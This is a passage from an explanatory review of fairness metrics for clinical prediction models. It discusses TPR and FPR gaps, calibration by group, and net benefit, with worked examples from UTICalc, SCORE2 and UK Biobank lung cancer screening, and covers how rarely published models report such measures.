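| Cross-group AUROC, equity-scaled AUROC | Inadvisable for now | Too little validation |
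| TPR gap and FPR gap | Use with caution | Report both, at a threshold that matters |
| Worst-group TPR | Use with caution | Sensitive to small groups with extreme results |
| Gaps in expected calibration error or calibration-in-the-large | Use with caution | Add a calibration plot for each group and a measure of discrimination |
| AUROC gap | Recommended if | Paired with a calibration measure |
| Subgroup net benefit | Recommended if | There is a clear clinical rationale |

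One reason to reject EDDI and accuracy gaps is that error rates are "improper", meaning that a model with wrong risks can score better than one with correct risks. Suppose 100 patients each have a true risk of 20%, and doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is at least 10%. A correct model flags all 100 and is wrong about 80 of them. A model that gives everyone a risk of 5% flags nobody and is wrong about only 20. The second model's error rate is a quarter of the first's, but its net benefit is zero, while the first model's is 0.11 per patient. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* that every measure calculated from yes-or-no predictions has this fault unless the threshold is 50% or equal to the prevalence.

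The verdicts are expert judgments. Matos and colleagues did not test the metrics on simulated or real patients, and they call for studies that do. Some verdicts are still easy to check. For example, EDDI can be zero when a model misses far more disease in one group than in another, and the size of an equalised-odds gap depends on how an analyst combines the true-positive and false-positive rates.

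Some of the reviewers' other judgments have less support. They reject cross-group AUROC because too few studies have validated it, but they recommend subgroup net benefit while saying that it also needs further evaluation. Net benefit has a sounder basis in decision theory, which may justify the different treatment. Their clinical example of net benefit is the diabetes study, but their summary mistakenly gives two of the study's scores, 9,435 and 9,597, as the numbers of Asian and Black participants. Rejecting the entropy index as too complex is a judgment about what readers can understand and doesn't show that the index gives wrong answers.

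Before choosing a metric, the reviewers also ask whether the outcome labels are acceptable. If the labels reflect unequal access to care, they suggest metrics that ignore the labels, such as conditional statistical parity, which compares how often a model flags patients from different groups who have the same clinical need. Pfohl and colleagues prefer to test calibration against a better outcome measure, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with chronic conditions instead of cost. When a hospital has such a measure, this test is more informative because it shows whether differences in flagging match differences in illness.

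### Screening, when a missed case does the harm

For a screening test, the TPR in each group is the natural starting point. How much it matters relative to the FPR depends on the prevalence and the threshold. A one-point fall in TPR lowers net benefit by 0.01 × prevalence, and a one-point rise in FPR lowers it by 0.01 × (1 − prevalence) × w. Dividing the first by the second gives

odds of having the disease / odds at the threshold.

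A point of true-positive rate (TPR) matters more than a point of false-positive rate (FPR) when the odds of the outcome are higher than the odds at the decision threshold. UTICalc, a calculator for urinary tract infections in young children with fever, recommends taking a urine sample by catheter at a risk of 2% or more. About 7% of feverish children under two who come to emergency departments have a urinary tract infection, so a point of TPR is worth nearly four points of FPR. An equal-opportunity gap, which compares TPR between groups, is therefore a sensible main measure for this decision.

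The opposite holds for lung cancer screening in UK Biobank, where Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues used a threshold of 1.5%. Even in the most deprived fifth of participants, only about 0.7% developed lung cancer within six years. A one-point rise in FPR therefore does more than twice as much harm as a one-point fall in TPR, and a report of missed cancers alone would leave out most of the harm.

UTICalc also shows that a smaller equal-opportunity gap doesn't guarantee better outcomes. Its developers replaced race, a predictor in the first version, with fever duration and history of infection. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in 292 children. The change reduced the TPR gap between Black and other children from 44 to 14 points. Among Black children, 27 newly qualified for a catheter and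 7 no longer did, while among the others 8 newly qualified and 35 no longer did.

The researchers then built a decision tree to estimate how well off the children would be after the catheter, the urine test and any antibiotics. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.950 with both versions, and the change in the difference between the two racial groups was not statistically significant.

This is weak evidence that the change made no difference to children. The researchers valued each result mainly by the medical bill, such as $900 or $1,300 for an emergency visit, and did not include the discomfort of a catheter or lasting harm from an untreated infection. The TPR gap is also uncertain. With the first version, its standard deviation across resamples of 100 children was 34 points, probably because few Black children in the test set had an infection.

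A screening report should give each group's TPR and FPR at the threshold in use, with the number of cases and a confidence interval. Net benefit can show whether screening with the model is better for each group than testing everybody or nobody.

### Preventive treatment at a fixed risk

When doctors treat patients at or above a fixed risk, the main measure is each group's calibration curve near that risk. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) gives an example of the problem with checking only overall calibration. A model gives each of 50 men and 50 women a risk of either 80% or 20%, and doctors treat patients whose risk is at least 50%.

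| | Given a risk of 80% | True risk | Given a risk of 20% | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10 | 40% | 40 | 10% |
| Women | 40 | 90% | 10 | 60% |

Of the 50 people with a prediction of 80%, 40 have the outcome, and of the 50 with a prediction of 20%, 10 have it. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated overall. Its net benefit is 0.30, compared with zero for treating everybody or treating nobody.

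For men alone, though, the model's net benefit is −0.04, so doctors would do better to treat none of them. For women alone it is 0.64, but treating every woman would give 0.68. The model is worse than a simple rule within each sex, so its overall advantage comes entirely from telling men from women. A calibration plot for each sex would reveal the problem, and net benefit by sex would measure how much it worsens treatment decisions.

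Net benefit is also limited when treatment works better in some groups than in others, because its unit is the value of treating one sick patient. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness*, illustrate this with SCORE2, a European model of ten-year cardiovascular risk. They compared using SCORE2 at a threshold of 3% with giving cholesterol-lowering drugs to everybody. Among men, the net benefit of SCORE2 per 10,000 people was 16 lower than that of treating everybody, while among women it was about 35 higher. In a population with equal numbers of men and women, it is 9 higher on average.

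In a meta-analysis of trials, the drugs prevented 28% of major vascular events in men and 15% in women. Multiplying each difference by the effect in that sex gives a loss of 4.5 in men and a gain of 5.2 in women, so SCORE2 is still better overall than treating everybody. If the drugs prevented only 12% of events in women, the gain would fall to 4.1 and treating everybody would be better. This happens when the effect in men is more than 2.16 times the effect in women, and in the trials it was 1.87 times.

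The researchers chose the 3% threshold to illustrate the problem, not to recommend it. They suspect that poor calibration in men caused the loss at that threshold. If so, recalibrating SCORE2 for men should remove it. A hospital that can't recalibrate a model can check its net benefit in each group. When the model has higher net benefit than the alternative in every group, differences in how well treatment works can't reverse the overall result.

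### A limited number of places

Some decisions have one result that nearly everybody wants, such as a place on a care programme. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, call these decisions "polar" and argue that fairness concerns apply specifically to them, for example when a hospital allocates scarce resources among patients who could all benefit. Moving a place from one group to another harms one patient and helps another, so closing a gap this way is levelling down only if places go unused or go to people who benefit much less.

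When places are limited, the cut-off depends on capacity instead of the balance of benefit and harm. Pfohl and colleagues note that a calibrated model with one cut-off can then leave more unmet need in one group than in another. Suppose the hospital in the two-group example has only 800 places. Each group has 800 patients with a true risk of 60%, so any division of the places among these patients reaches 480 sick patients on average. Net benefit is therefore the same however the places are divided, and the hospital has to decide on other grounds.

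Real risks vary more, so favouring one group usually involves some loss. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues estimated that loss for lung cancer screening in 480,488 people. At the 1.5% threshold, their models flagged just under 5% of people for a scan. They then limited scans to 3% or 1% of people and tried different thresholds for the most deprived fifth and everyone else.

They looked for combinations of thresholds that no other combination could beat on net benefit both overall and in the most deprived fifth. When 3% of people were scanned, moving between these combinations changed net benefit in the most deprived fifth by up to 4.2 per 10,000 and overall net benefit by only 0.8. When 1% were scanned, the changes were 2.8 and 0.7. Giving priority to deprived people therefore reduced overall net benefit slightly in this case, though the model's total gain for the most deprived fifth with no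 limit on scans was only 5 per 10,000.

Within-group AUROC is a poor guide to such decisions because it can be high even when the model ranks a whole group too low, as in the earlier example of eight patients. An audit should compare the actual needs of patients in different groups who have the same score, especially near the cut-off, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. The overall error rate and EDDI are particularly unsuitable because they count every sick patient left out for lack of places as a model error.

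### What published models report

Papers on clinical prediction models rarely include any of these measures. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree et al., 2025) reviewed 45 highly cited papers from high-impact journals, 23 on cardiovascular disease and 22 on COVID-19. None evaluated a fairness metric. Some compared AUROCs between sexes or racial groups, but few discussed what the differences meant for fairness.

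Many of the studies couldn't have measured racial gaps reliably. Only 24 of the 45 had data on race or ethnicity, and in 18 of those, more than half the patients came from one group. Eight studies built separate models by sex, but none did so by race or ethnicity.

The review covers only two diseases. It also includes only highly cited papers published by 2023, which favours older work, so practice may have improved since. Other reviews found somewhat more reporting. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* cites one in which fewer than a quarter of 20 studies reported any fairness metric. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* found that 18 of 23 studies considered equity in some form, but few formally evaluated whether a model performed equally well across groups.

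The main reporting guideline for clinical prediction models is TRIPOD+AI, which in 2024 updated a 2015 checklist to cover machine learning. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues count 11 of its 27 items as urging developers to consider the effect on underserved groups. In line with the guideline, they say researchers should concentrate on groups with known health inequalities, because small samples make it impossible to study every group. Lotfinia and colleagues note that reporting guidelines now recommend giving a model's performance in patient subgroups.

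Matos and colleagues find that TRIPOD+AI and similar guidelines treat fairness cautiously and in little detail, which they attribute partly to a lack of agreement about the metrics. They also find that published fairness metrics seldom come with confidence intervals, and that researchers have largely not worked out how many patients a fairness evaluation needs.
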